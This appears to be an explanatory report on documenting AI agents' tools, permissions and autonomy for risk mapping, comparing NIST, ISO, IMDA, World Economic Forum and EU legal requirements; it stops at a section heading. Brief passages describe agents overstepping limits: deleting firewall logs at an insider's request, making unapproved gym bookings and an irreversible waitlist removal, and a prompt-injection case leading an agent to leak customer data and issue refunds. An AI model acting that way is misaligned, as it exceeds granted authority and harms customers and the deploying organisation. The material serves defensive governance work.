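# Documenting an AI agent's tools, decision authority and autonomy limits for risk assessment

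## What an agent record describes and why risk mapping needs one

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, while an agent can also change a booking, write to a database, email a supplier or make a payment. An agent record describes one such system as an organisation actually runs it, covering which tools the agent can use, what it may decide alone, and when a person has to step in. Its main readers are people who did not build the agent but must judge what could go wrong with it, such as risk managers, auditors and security reviewers.

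The document has no settled name. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies adopting agents, calls it the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a bill of materials, the software engineering term for a list of a program's components. Practitioners in the study *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted an "agent card" similar to a nutrition label. This report calls all three agent records. They differ in length and format, but all describe an agent's tools, permissions and autonomy.

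### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. The model plans a next step, the system acts on the plan using its tools, the outcome comes back as new input, and the cycle repeats. Under this definition, a system without such a loop is not an agent. The report uses "plan" to mean only that the model produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it.

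An agent's model turns input into output, mostly text. A surrounding program, the harness, uses tools to translate that output into actions, then feeds the results back to the model. A tool is anything, including another agent, that the agent can call to read from or act on another system. Vendors also call tools extensions, skills or plugins, according to *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the security foundation OWASP's catalogue of weaknesses in language-model applications.

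Suppose a retailer uses an agent to answer customer-service tickets, and a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The harness assembles the context, which consists of the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of its tools and the customer's message. The model processes this context and produces a request to look up the order. The harness runs the look-up and adds the result to the context. The model processes the longer context and produces a request for the customer's record, then one for a refund, then one for a confirmation email. The loop stops when the model produces a closing message instead of another request. The refund is issued only when the harness executes the request for it, so a person can still refuse it before then.

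The illustration has fixed facts:

- The agent handles 2,000 tickets a day with about four tool calls each, or some 8,000 calls.
- Its six tools look up orders, read customer records, fetch web pages, send email, issue refunds and hand a case to a person.
- It issues about 100 refunds a day alone, averaging $40, and sends about 60 more for approval.

So around $4,000 leaves the company each day on the agent's decision alone, or close to $1.5 million a year. Roughly one in eighty of the agent's tool calls account for all of that money.

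This deployment goes further than the customer-facing ones that Reid and colleagues heard about when they consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026. In those deployments, the typical agent follows a handbook of standard procedures, answers from retrieved documents, and declines when it finds no source. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-authored with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A retailer that gives an agent customer records and a refund tool has probably gone beyond that advice, and someone will want to see the retailer's reasoning.

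### Ability, permission and independence

When people discuss how "powerful" an agent is, they often don't distinguish between what it can do, what it is allowed to do, and how much it does without asking.

The word for ability is action-space: everything the agent is able to do, given its tools and the permissions on them. Counting tools is a poor way to measure it. A computer-use agent has in effect one tool, a computer with a browser. As IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) points out, such an agent can take any action that a person could take with the same equipment. (IMDA is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.)

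An agent's authority is what the organisation has allowed it to do. This may be much less than the agent is able to do, and organisations easily leave that gap open. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent has broad write access across the file system so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this even when the request comes from outside the privileged IT group, though presumably no one at the company meant it to delete logs. The World Economic Forum reports that member organisations it worked with could describe what an agent was capable of but struggled to define what it should have authority to do.

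Singapore's IMDA and the World Economic Forum use "authority" differently. IMDA puts it in brackets after "action-space", nearly as a synonym, and defines both by the tools the agent may use and its permissions on them. The World Economic Forum uses it for the permissions an organisation grants, which can include the power to make binding commitments on the organisation's behalf if explicitly granted. The second usage suits a record better because it separates what an agent can do from what it is permitted to do. Anyone copying IMDA's wording into a record should check which of the two they mean.

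Autonomy is the degree to which an agent chooses and carries out its steps without a person directing it. The sources define it similarly, but IMDA's account has two ingredients, the freedom that the instructions leave the agent and the level of human involvement. An agent that follows a fixed procedure exactly and never pauses for approval would be moderately autonomous on IMDA's account. It would be highly autonomous for Reid and colleagues, whose glossary ties autonomy to how rarely the agent stops for a person. If a record has only "high" or "low" in this field, the reader can't tell which ingredient the writer had in mind.

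An agent's ability, independence and permission vary separately. One of IMDA's examples is a software-engineering agent that can browse the web and read and modify files, but only with human approval at each step, so its action-space is large and its autonomy small. An agent that could only issue refunds, but needed no approval, would have a small action-space and could use its one tool repeatedly without anyone checking. If company policy capped refunds but the tool accepted any amount, this agent would be able to issue larger refunds than it was authorized to.

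OWASP traces damaging agent actions to a roughly similar set of causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Functionality and access permissions both widen what an agent can do, so two of these causes concern ability. None quite captures authority, meaning what the organisation has agreed to.

A decision boundary is a stated limit between what the agent may decide alone, what needs approval and what it must never do. In the retailer illustration, one such boundary separates the 100 refunds a day that the agent issues alone from the 60 that go to an employee. Machine-learning engineers use the same term for the surface at which a classifier switches from one label to another, such as from "spam" to "not spam". Since engineers will read the record too, it should include a one-line definition of the term.

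### Where risk mapping comes in

Risk mapping means establishing a system's context, parts, uses and possible harms before anyone measures or treats the risks. The term comes from the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern** puts in place the policies, roles and accountability on which the other functions rely.
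- **Map** establishes what the system is for, where and by whom people will use it, what it consists of and whom it could affect.
- **Measure** tests and tracks the risks that mapping has turned up.
- **Manage** covers the response to those risks, including the decision to live with some of them.

NIST lists Map second but does not impose an order. It expects most organisations to start with Map once some governance exists, and to return to it as the system and its surroundings change. NIST is revising the framework.

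By the end of mapping, an organisation should know enough to make an initial go/no-go decision on designing, developing or deploying the system. The results also form the basis for Measure and Manage, so omissions carry over into both. If the refund tool is missing from the record, the organisation is unlikely to test it and will not have set a limit on it.

NIST also explains that this knowledge is often missing because the people in charge of one part of an AI system frequently cannot see the other parts. Agents make this worse because different people hold the relevant facts and have little reason to talk to each other. In the retailer example, the model's supplier knows how the model performs in tests, an engineer knows which credentials the refund tool holds, and the head of customer service knows which refunds she would want to see before they go out. None of them could map the agent's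 risks alone, but if they met and combined what they know, they would produce something close to an agent record.

### Why a description of the model is not enough

Model makers commonly publish a model card, a short document on a model's purpose, architecture and training data. The argument for writing something further has four steps:

1. An agent can do harm through its actions, beyond any harm its words do.
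2. The actions open to it depend on its tools and its permissions on them.
3. Two deployments of the same model can differ in tools and permissions, and so carry different risks.
4. A description of the model alone therefore cannot settle the risk of either deployment.

A recent Australian case shows, on a small scale, how an agent's actions can cause harm. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal. Without the ability to change bookings, the same model could at worst have suggested doing so. Words can also cause harm, and a model card has some bearing on that risk, but actions add harms that words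 alone could not cause.

The Australian Signals Directorate says that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". This is best read as a claim about the most damage an agent could do. The likelihood of damage also depends on other things, including how often the agent reads material from strangers and how well the model handles it.

The difference between two deployments is easiest to see under attack. Suppose the retailer also runs its model in a second agent that can only look up orders and hand cases to a person. An attacker tries prompt injection, planting text that the model will treat as an instruction. A successful attack on the second agent produces a misleading reply, some order details or an unnecessary hand-off. The six-tool agent can pick up the planted text from a web page it fetches, then read customer records and email personal data outside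 the company. It can also issue refunds. The model is equally vulnerable to prompt injection in both deployments, and its model card would be identical.

The World Economic Forum extends this point from the model to the whole agent. The same agent can pose very different risks depending on which organisational or technical boundaries it crosses, for instance whether it works inside one company's systems or on a platform that several companies share. The record therefore has to describe the deployment, because a supplier's product description has some of the same weakness as a model card.

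The model still matters because its weaknesses affect how often an agent goes wrong with the tools it has. Reid and colleagues list familiar weaknesses of language models: they fabricate answers, lose track of a task over long contexts and react to small changes in wording. The World Economic Forum also warns that many agents in one company may run on the same model, so a single flaw can reach all of them at once. A reviewer who looked only at separate agent records could miss that risk unless each record names its model and version. It makes sense for the agent record to refer to the model's documentation and add to it, as Dutta and Moharir designed theirs to do.

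Some proposals already extend documentation part of the way from models to systems. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues for "system cards" on the ground that risk lies at the boundary of the whole system (data, model and product together), an argument it credits to Meta. For agents, the participants in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* wanted to add three items to the usual contents of a model card: the tools and other entities the agent interacts with, its autonomy level, and evidence that it has only the access its job requires (least privilege). They were particularly concerned that agents would inherit a human user's broad entitlements.

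Dutta and Moharir compared four kinds of bill of materials across 16 features relevant to agents, including tool permissions, approval gates and the scope of credentials. The software version covered 1 of the 16, two versions for AI and machine learning covered 1.5 and 2, and their own covered 14. They assigned the scores themselves, using features their format was meant to capture, so the size of its lead is weak evidence. The gap in coverage is still easy to confirm by hand. A software bill of materials can show that an agent imports a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an email outside the company without approval.

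## What risk-management frameworks ask organisations to record

Organisations can start from several published voluntary frameworks when documenting an agent. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 date from 2023 and cover all kinds of AI systems. Singapore's IMDA and the World Economic Forum wrote theirs specifically for agents, and both current versions date from May 2026. The 2026 frameworks address an agent's tools and authority directly, while the 2023 documents mostly leave readers to infer them. Companies that already report against NIST or ISO will want to know which of those headings an agent record can fill, so that they don't have to start again.

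### What the 2023 frameworks cover

NIST's framework has four functions, each divided into numbered subcategories that describe outcomes an organisation should have in place. It is meant for organisations that design, develop, deploy, evaluate or acquire AI systems, so both providers and deployers could use it. An organisation may select only the parts it wants, as the framework is not a checklist. A company can therefore follow it in good faith and still write very little about its agents.

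Eight of the subcategories relate most directly to an agent's tools, authority and autonomy. The table quotes the main words of each and shows what an agent record would supply, using the invented retailer's customer-service agent as an example.

| Subcategory | NIST's wording | What the retailer's record supplies | Missing from the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1 | "prospective settings in which the AI system will be deployed" | The ticket queue, the customers who write in, the systems the agent touches | Which of those systems the agent can change |
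| Map 2.1 | "specific tasks and methods used to implement the tasks" | Order look-ups, emails and refunds, and the loop in which the model requests them | Systems that act (the examples are classifiers, generative models and recommenders) |
| Map 2.2 | "how system output may be utilized and overseen by humans" | The 60 refunds a day that an employee sees first | Outputs that take effect without a reader |
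| Map 3.3 | "Targeted application scope is specified and documented" | Tasks in scope and out of scope | The difference between what the agent can do and what it may do |
| Map 3.5 | "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented" | Who approves refunds, and when the agent hands over a case | How far the agent goes between checks |
| Map 4.1 | "Approaches for mapping AI technology and legal risks of its components" | The six tools, each with its owner or supplier | The permissions on each tool |
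| Map 4.2 | "Internal risk controls for components of the AI system" | Any limit on the refund and email tools | Whether the limit is in the tool or only in the agent's instructions |
| Govern 1.6 | "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems" | An inventory entry that leads to the full record | An inventory of each system's tools |

The words "agent", "tool", "permission", "authority" and "autonomy" do not appear in any Govern or Map subcategory, which is unsurprising given the framework's age. The subcategories still cover most of these topics if they are interpreted broadly.

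A tool inventory fits naturally under Map 4.1 and 4.2, provided that tools count as components. A web-search service from an outside company clearly counts, since NIST mentions third-party software. The retailer's refund tool is less clear. If it is part of a payment system that existed long before the agent, a team could reasonably treat it as something the agent uses rather than as part of the AI system. The tool might then go unmonitored, because Measure 2.4 covers monitoring of the system and its components "as identified in the map function". It is safer to count every tool as a component, however old it is and whoever owns it.

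Map 2.2 does not fully fit agents, because it assumes that a person decides what to do with the system's output. It calls for enough information to help that person "when making decisions and taking subsequent actions". This works for the refunds that go to an employee for approval, but the agent issues the other 100 refunds a day itself. A record therefore has to state which outputs take effect without a person's approval, even though Map 2.2 does not call for this.

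The framework gives the least support for documenting decision authority. Map 3.3 ties an application's scope to its capability, context and category, and the retailer could satisfy it with a line such as "customer service for existing orders". From that line, a reviewer would learn the agent's purpose but not whether it may refund $400 or promise a replacement lamp. Map 1.5, on documenting risk tolerances, and Map 3.2, on the costs of errors, help a little. The roughly $4,000 a day that the company pays out on the agent's decision belongs under Map 3.2, and the retailer could then base its approval threshold on the risk tolerance it has stated under Map 1.5.

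NIST's supporting material discusses autonomy. Govern 3.2 covers roles and responsibilities for "human-AI configurations". NIST's companion Playbook suggests ways to reach each outcome, and myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.4*, which appears to reproduce part of the Playbook, describes these configurations as ranging from fully autonomous to fully manual. A system might decide for itself, defer to an expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. This passage explains an outcome about the proficiency of operators and practitioners. Its terms are useful for writing a record, but it does not require anyone to state where a particular agent falls in that range.

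Govern 1.6 is the easiest provision to satisfy on paper. NIST asks for mechanisms to keep an inventory of AI systems, with resources that match the organisation's priorities, but does not specify how detailed each entry should be, so one spreadsheet row reading "customer-service agent" would arguably be enough.

The subcategory numbers in the table may change when NIST revises the framework. NIST's *Map*, the Playbook's page on the Map function, says the Playbook will be updated only after that revision. A record that cites subcategories should name the edition it used.

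ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, is a standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation governs all its AI. Auditors can certify an organisation against it, but the certificate covers the management system, so a certified company could still have little documentation for an individual agent.

NIST has published a crosswalk that matches its own outcomes to the final draft of the ISO standard. It pairs the inventory outcome, Govern 1.6, with five ISO controls: resource documentation, data resources, tooling resources, system and computing resources, and human resources. Together these suggest that an inventory entry should record what a system depends on as well as its name. "Tooling resources" probably refers to the software and methods that people use to build and run an AI system, not to the functions an agent can call. Someone who lists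 the refund tool under that control should explain why, because an auditor may expect a list of development software. The control numbers also need checking against the published standard, since the crosswalk refers to the draft.

### NIST's work on agents, and an outside proposal

NIST has begun separate work on agents. On 17 February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched an initiative covering industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). The standards work is meant to produce voluntary guidelines (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026).

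The initiative began with public consultation. NIST (2026) issued a request for information, open until 9 March, seeking examples and recommendations on agent security from people who build, deploy or study agents. In a concept paper open for comment until 2 April, NIST (2026) asked how organisations use agents, what problems agents raise that other software does not, and which standards guide their identity and access management. It also asked in more detail about authorization, auditing and non-repudiation (being able to prove afterwards who did something). CAISI planned listening sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular sectors. These consultations do not specify what an organisation should record, but they suggest that NIST's eventual guidance will cover which agent acted, with whose permission, and with what proof.

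Those questions are hard to answer in a static document. Current authorization systems typically assign fixed permissions in advance, as IMDA points out, but an agent may act for several users with different entitlements, or create sub-agents and pass work to them. If the retailer's agent had broader access when a supervisor used it than when a trainee did, a record with one permission per tool would be wrong for at least one of them.

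Meta Intelligence reports that NIST plans to release the first version of an "AI Agent Interoperability Profile" in the fourth quarter of 2026, and that the initiative takes two existing protocols as its baseline: MCP, which agents use to communicate with tools, and A2A, which they use to communicate with each other. Neither NIST's launch announcement nor its page on the initiative mentions the profile or either protocol. Meta Intelligence also lists the three pillars as interoperability, security, and testing and evaluation, which doesn't match NIST's list. NIST may have had plans that it left off those two pages, but a company should look for the profile on NIST's site before scheduling any work around it. Such a profile would presumably cover how agents connect to other systems, so it would help more with a tool inventory than with decision boundaries.

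The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a draft "Agentic Profile" from March 2026 that builds on NIST's framework but is not a NIST document. The draft proposes dimensions for describing tools and tiers for describing autonomy, and it includes a table of NIST subcategories. Anyone who uses that table should keep NIST's wording beside it. No Govern or Map subcategory mentions tools or autonomy, so any requirement about them next to a number such as Map 4.1 must be the alliance's addition. The addition may well be worth adopting, but a company shouldn't tell a customer or an auditor that NIST asks for it.

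In IMDA's framework, "CSA" means the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, which has its own draft on securing agents.

### Frameworks written for agents

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies on the first version. The framework addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Its four parts are to assess and bound the risks upfront, make humans meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls, and enable end users to act responsibly.

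IMDA shows how the parts fit together with a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that people use as a personal assistant through chat applications. OpenClaw launched with few security controls. Under the first part, IMDA advises against running it unmodified on systems that handle sensitive data or payments, and against building one all-powerful agent where several narrow ones would do. Under the second, the organisation sets the level of autonomy according to how sensitive the data is and how critical the task is. It also enforces human approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt. The third part covers tightening the default configuration, giving the agent its own identity and credentials, testing the restrictions by attempting forbidden actions, and logging what the agent does. The fourth covers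 staff training.

Much of this concerns what to do, with documentation as a by-product. The requests that most affect a record are spread across the framework:

- Each agent should have a unique identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department.
- A central system should issue and track every agent's identity, along with the permissions attached to it.
- The organisation should record the capacity in which an agent acts, such as independently or on behalf of a particular user.
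- When a person delegates authority to an agent, the organisation should record the delegation, and the person should not hand over more than they hold themselves.
- Users should know the agent's range of actions, its access to data and their own responsibilities.

The central register goes well beyond Govern 1.6. A security reviewer could use it, instead of opening each record, to find out which agents in the company can send external email. The framework covers tools mainly by limiting each agent to the tools and data its task needs. It covers autonomy through the procedure an agent must follow and the points at which a person approves its actions. IMDA tells organisations to define these limits but does not prescribe a format for recording them.

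In IMDA's illustration of how to divide responsibilities, senior leaders define the permitted uses and the limits on data access, product teams define the agent's design and requirements, and cybersecurity teams set baseline security guardrails. An agent record would therefore need contributions from all three.

The framework comes with about a dozen company case studies, and the one from the Singapore bank OCBC shows that a useful statement can be short. OCBC's private-banking subsidiary uses agents to read client documents, such as tax submissions and property papers, and draft a memo on the source of each client's wealth. The bank states three limits. The agents perform only narrow tasks such as extraction, drafting and checking; they run only when a predefined workflow triggers them; and they have no authority to decide anything, since people validate the result. This gives a good deal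 of information about the agents' autonomy and authority, but almost nothing about their permissions on the bank's systems. The case study describes the design and includes no figures on how often reviewers catch mistakes.

The World Economic Forum comes closest to providing a form to fill in. Its Agent Capability and Authorization Profile authorises one agent system in one workflow. If the retailer also used its agent to answer suppliers, it would need a second profile. Agents that work together are treated as a single system for authorization, and the profile specifies each component's role, tools and memory. A separate company-wide policy, the agent guidelines, defines terms and sets out who holds which decision rights, so that these don't have to be decided again for each profile.

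The World Economic Forum requires a profile once an agent interacts with enterprise systems, works across teams, or performs consequential events, meaning outputs or actions with a significant legal, financial, security, safety or reputational effect. The small agents that employees increasingly build for themselves don't need a profile until they meet one of these conditions. The retailer's agent would need one as soon as it looked up an order, because it would then be interacting with an enterprise system.

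The profile has seven sections:

- Section A, identity and scope, states the agent's mission, the tasks inside and outside it, and what triggers escalation. It also names a deployment owner. For the retailer this might be the head of customer service.
- Section B, operating context, covers the workflow, users, systems, tools, classes of data and jurisdictions. It also places the deployment on a three-level scale, from agents inside one organisation to agents that interact across several organisations and platforms with no central authority. If the retailer's six tools all run within its own systems and controls, its agent is at the lowest level.
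- Section C, authority and consequential events, sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. Each consequential event gets a checkpoint and an approver, so the 60 refunds a day that need approval would appear here.
- Section D, controls and enforcement, gives the technical means of holding the agent to Section C. Every boundary needs an enforcement point, and for critical boundaries the organisation may not rely solely on another AI system to check that the agent is safe.
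- Section E, evaluation evidence and promotion gates, sets the tests the agent must pass before release and the evidence it needs before anyone widens its authority. The retailer might require some months of accurate refunds before raising the amount the agent can issue alone.
- Section F, monitoring, incidents and change log, begins shortly before release with a baseline of the agent's version, configuration and authority. Afterwards it accumulates incidents and changes.
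- Section G, sign-offs and re-authorization cadence, holds the approvals, the dates of the next reviews, and the changes that require fresh approval.

The organisation fills in the sections over three phases, each ending in a gate. During design and assessment, it completes Sections A to C, designs the controls and tests for D and E, and prepares the approval process for G. Before release, it implements the controls, runs the tests, starts monitoring and obtains the signatures. After release, it keeps Section F current and revisits the other sections when something changes. The level of detail can vary with the risk, so a small experiment needs much less than a business-critical system.

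The deployer is primarily responsible for the profile. The deployment owner leads on sections A and C. Developers contribute the technical description, often as an existing agent card, and implement the controls in section D. Risk and compliance staff review the draft, and both the deployment owner and an accountable risk owner must approve it before implementation begins. A supplier cannot complete the profile for a customer because it doesn't know what the customer is willing to delegate.

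Anyone adapting the profile will face a few problems. Information about tools is split across three sections, with the list in B, the permissions in C and the technical boundaries in D, so a reviewer has to read all three to get a full account of the refund tool. One remedy is a tool inventory that all three sections refer to. The risk classification has no lettered section of its own, although it determines the tests in Section E. The gate at the end of the design phase calls for sections A to E to be "fully developed and approved", but D and E are still plans at that stage. A company should decide what "complete" means for each gate before anyone has to sign off on it.

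There is also little evidence yet on how well the profile works. The World Economic Forum drew it from working-group meetings, workshops and interviews, and describes it as an early contribution towards a standard. The playbook lists faster deployment, lower risk and consistent decisions as intended outcomes, but includes no completed profile and no comparison of companies with and without one. The case for using it is that its questions are good. Most companies would probably find at least one that none of their staff could currently answer.

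The security agencies' guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (April 2026), which the US agencies CISA and NSA co-authored, advises keeping agents to low-risk tasks and warns about privileges. The scope section of a record can therefore state whether the agent's tasks are low-risk, and the warning is a reason to list each tool's permissions as well as its name.

### How the frameworks compare

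In the table, "explicit" means that a framework addresses the matter by name, and "implied" means that a broader request can reasonably cover it. The ISO/IEC 42001 row is narrower than the others because it draws only on the five controls that NIST pairs with its inventory outcome and on the World Economic Forum's description of the standard as covering policy, roles and operational controls.

| Framework | Tools | Decision authority | Autonomy |
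|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, Govern and Map (2023) | Implied, as components and third-party software | Implied, through application scope | Implied, through human oversight |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Implied, through documentation of resources | Implied, through roles and operational controls | Absent from the five controls |
| IMDA, version 1.5 (2026) | Explicit, as limits on access and a register of permissions | Explicit, with a record of delegations | Explicit, as a limit to set, with no fixed form for recording it |
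| World Economic Forum (2026) | Explicit, across sections B, C and D | Explicit, in section C | Explicit, in section C, with conditions for increasing it in E |

All four frameworks call for an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI systems to particular people or roles. NIST, IMDA and the World Economic Forum also agree that the organisation should define human oversight in advance and revisit its assessment as the system and its surroundings change. The two agent frameworks also favour limits that the system enforces over limits that exist only as instructions to the model. They differ mostly in the documentation they ask for. IMDA accepts a central register and a set of recorded decisions, while the World Economic Forum asks for one document per deployment, kept up to date.

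This agreement shouldn't count as four independent confirmations, because the World Economic Forum cites NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and IMDA's framework as models or points of alignment, and IMDA refers readers to an earlier World Economic Forum paper for its distinction between action-space and autonomy. Because the frameworks are related, a company can write one record along the lines of the World Economic Forum's profile and add NIST's subcategory numbers in the margin, instead of keeping a separate document for each framework.

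## What laws and supervisors require in writing

None of the main legal and supervisory texts in the EU, Singapore and the US explicitly requires companies to document all three of an agent's tools, decision authority and autonomy limits. The EU AI Act comes closest, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. Elsewhere, the duty to document usually applies to personal data or to a decision about a person, and it covers an agent's tools only where they involve one of those.

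To show the differences, suppose the retailer also uses an agent to screen job applicants. Like the customer-service agent, it looks up applications, reads candidate records, fetches web pages, sends email and hands cases to a person. Instead of a refund tool, it has a tool that rejects an application or moves it on to interview. Assume the retailer operates in both the EU and California.

### When the EU AI Act's documentation duties apply

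A system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, or because its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III. The fields in that annex include biometrics, education, migration, employment and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also shows a later deadline for some older systems that public authorities use. Other systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether giving an agent a new tool would count as such a change.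 A tool inventory dated before December 2027 would at least show the agent's design at that date.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were open for consultation until 23 June, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, so a company should check the final wording before relying on them. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the draft, a system is not high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the uses listed there. Human oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The draft also assesses agentic systems as a whole, so a provider presumably cannot avoid that class by splitting a screening agent into harmless-looking parts.

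On this reading, the customer-service agent is probably not high-risk, because Annex III does not list answering questions about orders. It would enter a listed use if the retailer let it assess customers' creditworthiness before offering them instalments, which might take only one new tool. The screening agent is high-risk from the start, because Annex III lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks within a listed use, but not if they profile people, and an agent that evaluates candidates from their records almost certainly profiles them.

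The provider must write most of the documentation. A retailer that builds a screening agent around a purchased model and puts it into service under its own name is both the agent's provider and its deployer. A retailer can also become the provider of a high-risk agent it bought if it substantially modifies the agent.

### What the Act requires for a high-risk agent

The relevant AI Act provisions are *Article 11*, *Annex IV*, *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*, all published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must let authorities and notified bodies (outside organisations that assess some systems) judge whether the system complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must create.

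Annex IV sets the minimum contents. Five of its items bear directly on an agent:

- **Outside connections (point 1(b)).** How the system "interacts with, or can be used to interact with" hardware and software outside it, including other AI systems.
- **Architecture (point 2(c)).** How the software components build on or feed into each other.
- **Human oversight (points 2(e) and 3).** An assessment of the oversight measures the system needs.
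- **Capabilities and foreseeable harm (point 3).** What the system can and cannot do well, and which unintended outcomes the provider can foresee.
- **Changes (point 6).** What the provider has altered over the system's life.

Point 1(b) is the nearest thing in the Act to a tool inventory. The words "can be used to" extend it beyond the connections that the provider expects the agent to use. Whether a tool counts as a component matters less here than under NIST's framework, because 1(b) covers tools outside the system and 2(c) covers those inside it. It is less clear that 1(b) covers permissions. The word "how" arguably includes them, since reading a candidate database and deleting from it are different ways of interacting with it. But a provider could still write only that the agent "connects to the applicant database" until an authority objects.

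Annex IV has no item for decision authority. The provider of the screening agent would describe the agent's intended purpose, main design choices and the oversight it needs. A careful provider would have to explain there whether the agent may reject a candidate on its own, but the annex doesn't require a list of permitted and forbidden actions.

Article 14 of the Act requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can hardly show that oversight matches the level of autonomy without stating that level. The Act provides no scale for it, so one provider might write "semi-autonomous" while another lists every step the agent takes between checks.

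Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing the system can override or reverse its output and halt it "in a safe state". This is harder for agents than for systems that only make recommendations. Nobody can recall a rejection email after a candidate has read it, so a person has to be able to intervene before the email tool runs. The record should also define a safe state. If someone stops the screening agent halfway through 200 applications, the record should show whether the remaining candidates stay in the queue or have already received a status that another system will act on.

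Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to deployers to include the intended purpose, known risks, performance limits, oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret logs. It has no equivalent of Annex IV's point 1(b), which covers the agent's outside connections. An authority could therefore receive a description of those connections that the company running the agent never sees.

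The deployer's duties in Article 26 are mostly things to do. Deployers must:

- use the system according to its instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months
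- inform workers before using the system in the workplace, and inform people when it makes or assists decisions about them.

"Authority" here means the overseer's authority, so a deployer could comply with every item without listing what the agent itself may do. It would still need some documents to prove compliance. According to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. The article recommends evidence of a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the trigger for intervening and the escalation route, along with a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This is professional advice on meeting Article 26 and goes further than Article 26's wording. Much of the recommended evidence would also belong in an agent record.

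### General-purpose models and the Commission's view of agents

The companies that supply the underlying general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 53, whatever customers use the models for. They must document how they trained and tested a model, and give companies that build on it information about its capabilities and limits, including how it can interact with outside software. This information covers the model's ability to call tools, but not which tools the retailer has connected.

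The Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. A model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when the Commission determines whether it poses systemic risk, which brings extra risk-management duties. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary", and its short answer contains no template for documenting an agent and no duty to list its tools.

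Article 50's transparency duty already applies to the customer-service agent, having taken effect on 2 August 2026. Customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, but the notice need not say that the system can issue refunds. The European Commission has adopted guidelines on how to comply.

### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both agents now, because both handle personal data. Three of its requirements matter here.

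Article 30 requires a written record of processing activities. The record covers the purposes, the categories of people and data, the recipients, any transfers abroad and, where possible, the retention periods and security measures. Each entry describes a processing activity, so the retailer's entry for customer service probably existed before the agent did. Replacing a human team with an agent might add only a new recipient to that entry, such as the company hosting the model.

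Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly when it involves new technology. The assessment must systematically describe the processing, evaluate whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The description of the six-tool agent would have to mention that it reads customer records, fetches pages written by strangers and can send email, because customer data could leak through that combination. The refund tool matters less to this assessment because its main risk is to the company's money. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's Article 13 instructions when they carry out the assessment.

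Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The company must also give people meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. Issuing a $40 refund is unlikely to have such an effect, but refusing one might, because a customer whose lamp arrived broken may have a legal right to a remedy. The retailer should therefore record whether the agent can refuse refunds as well as issue them.

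The screening agent falls under Article 22 if it rejects candidates alone, and adding a recruiter who clicks "confirm" may not change this. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it. An applicant ranking that recruiters almost always follow seems similar. The record would need to show how often recruiters depart from the ranking, since an approval step alone proves little. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, separately from the AI Omnibus, so the GDPR's wording needs checking before use.

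### Financial supervisors

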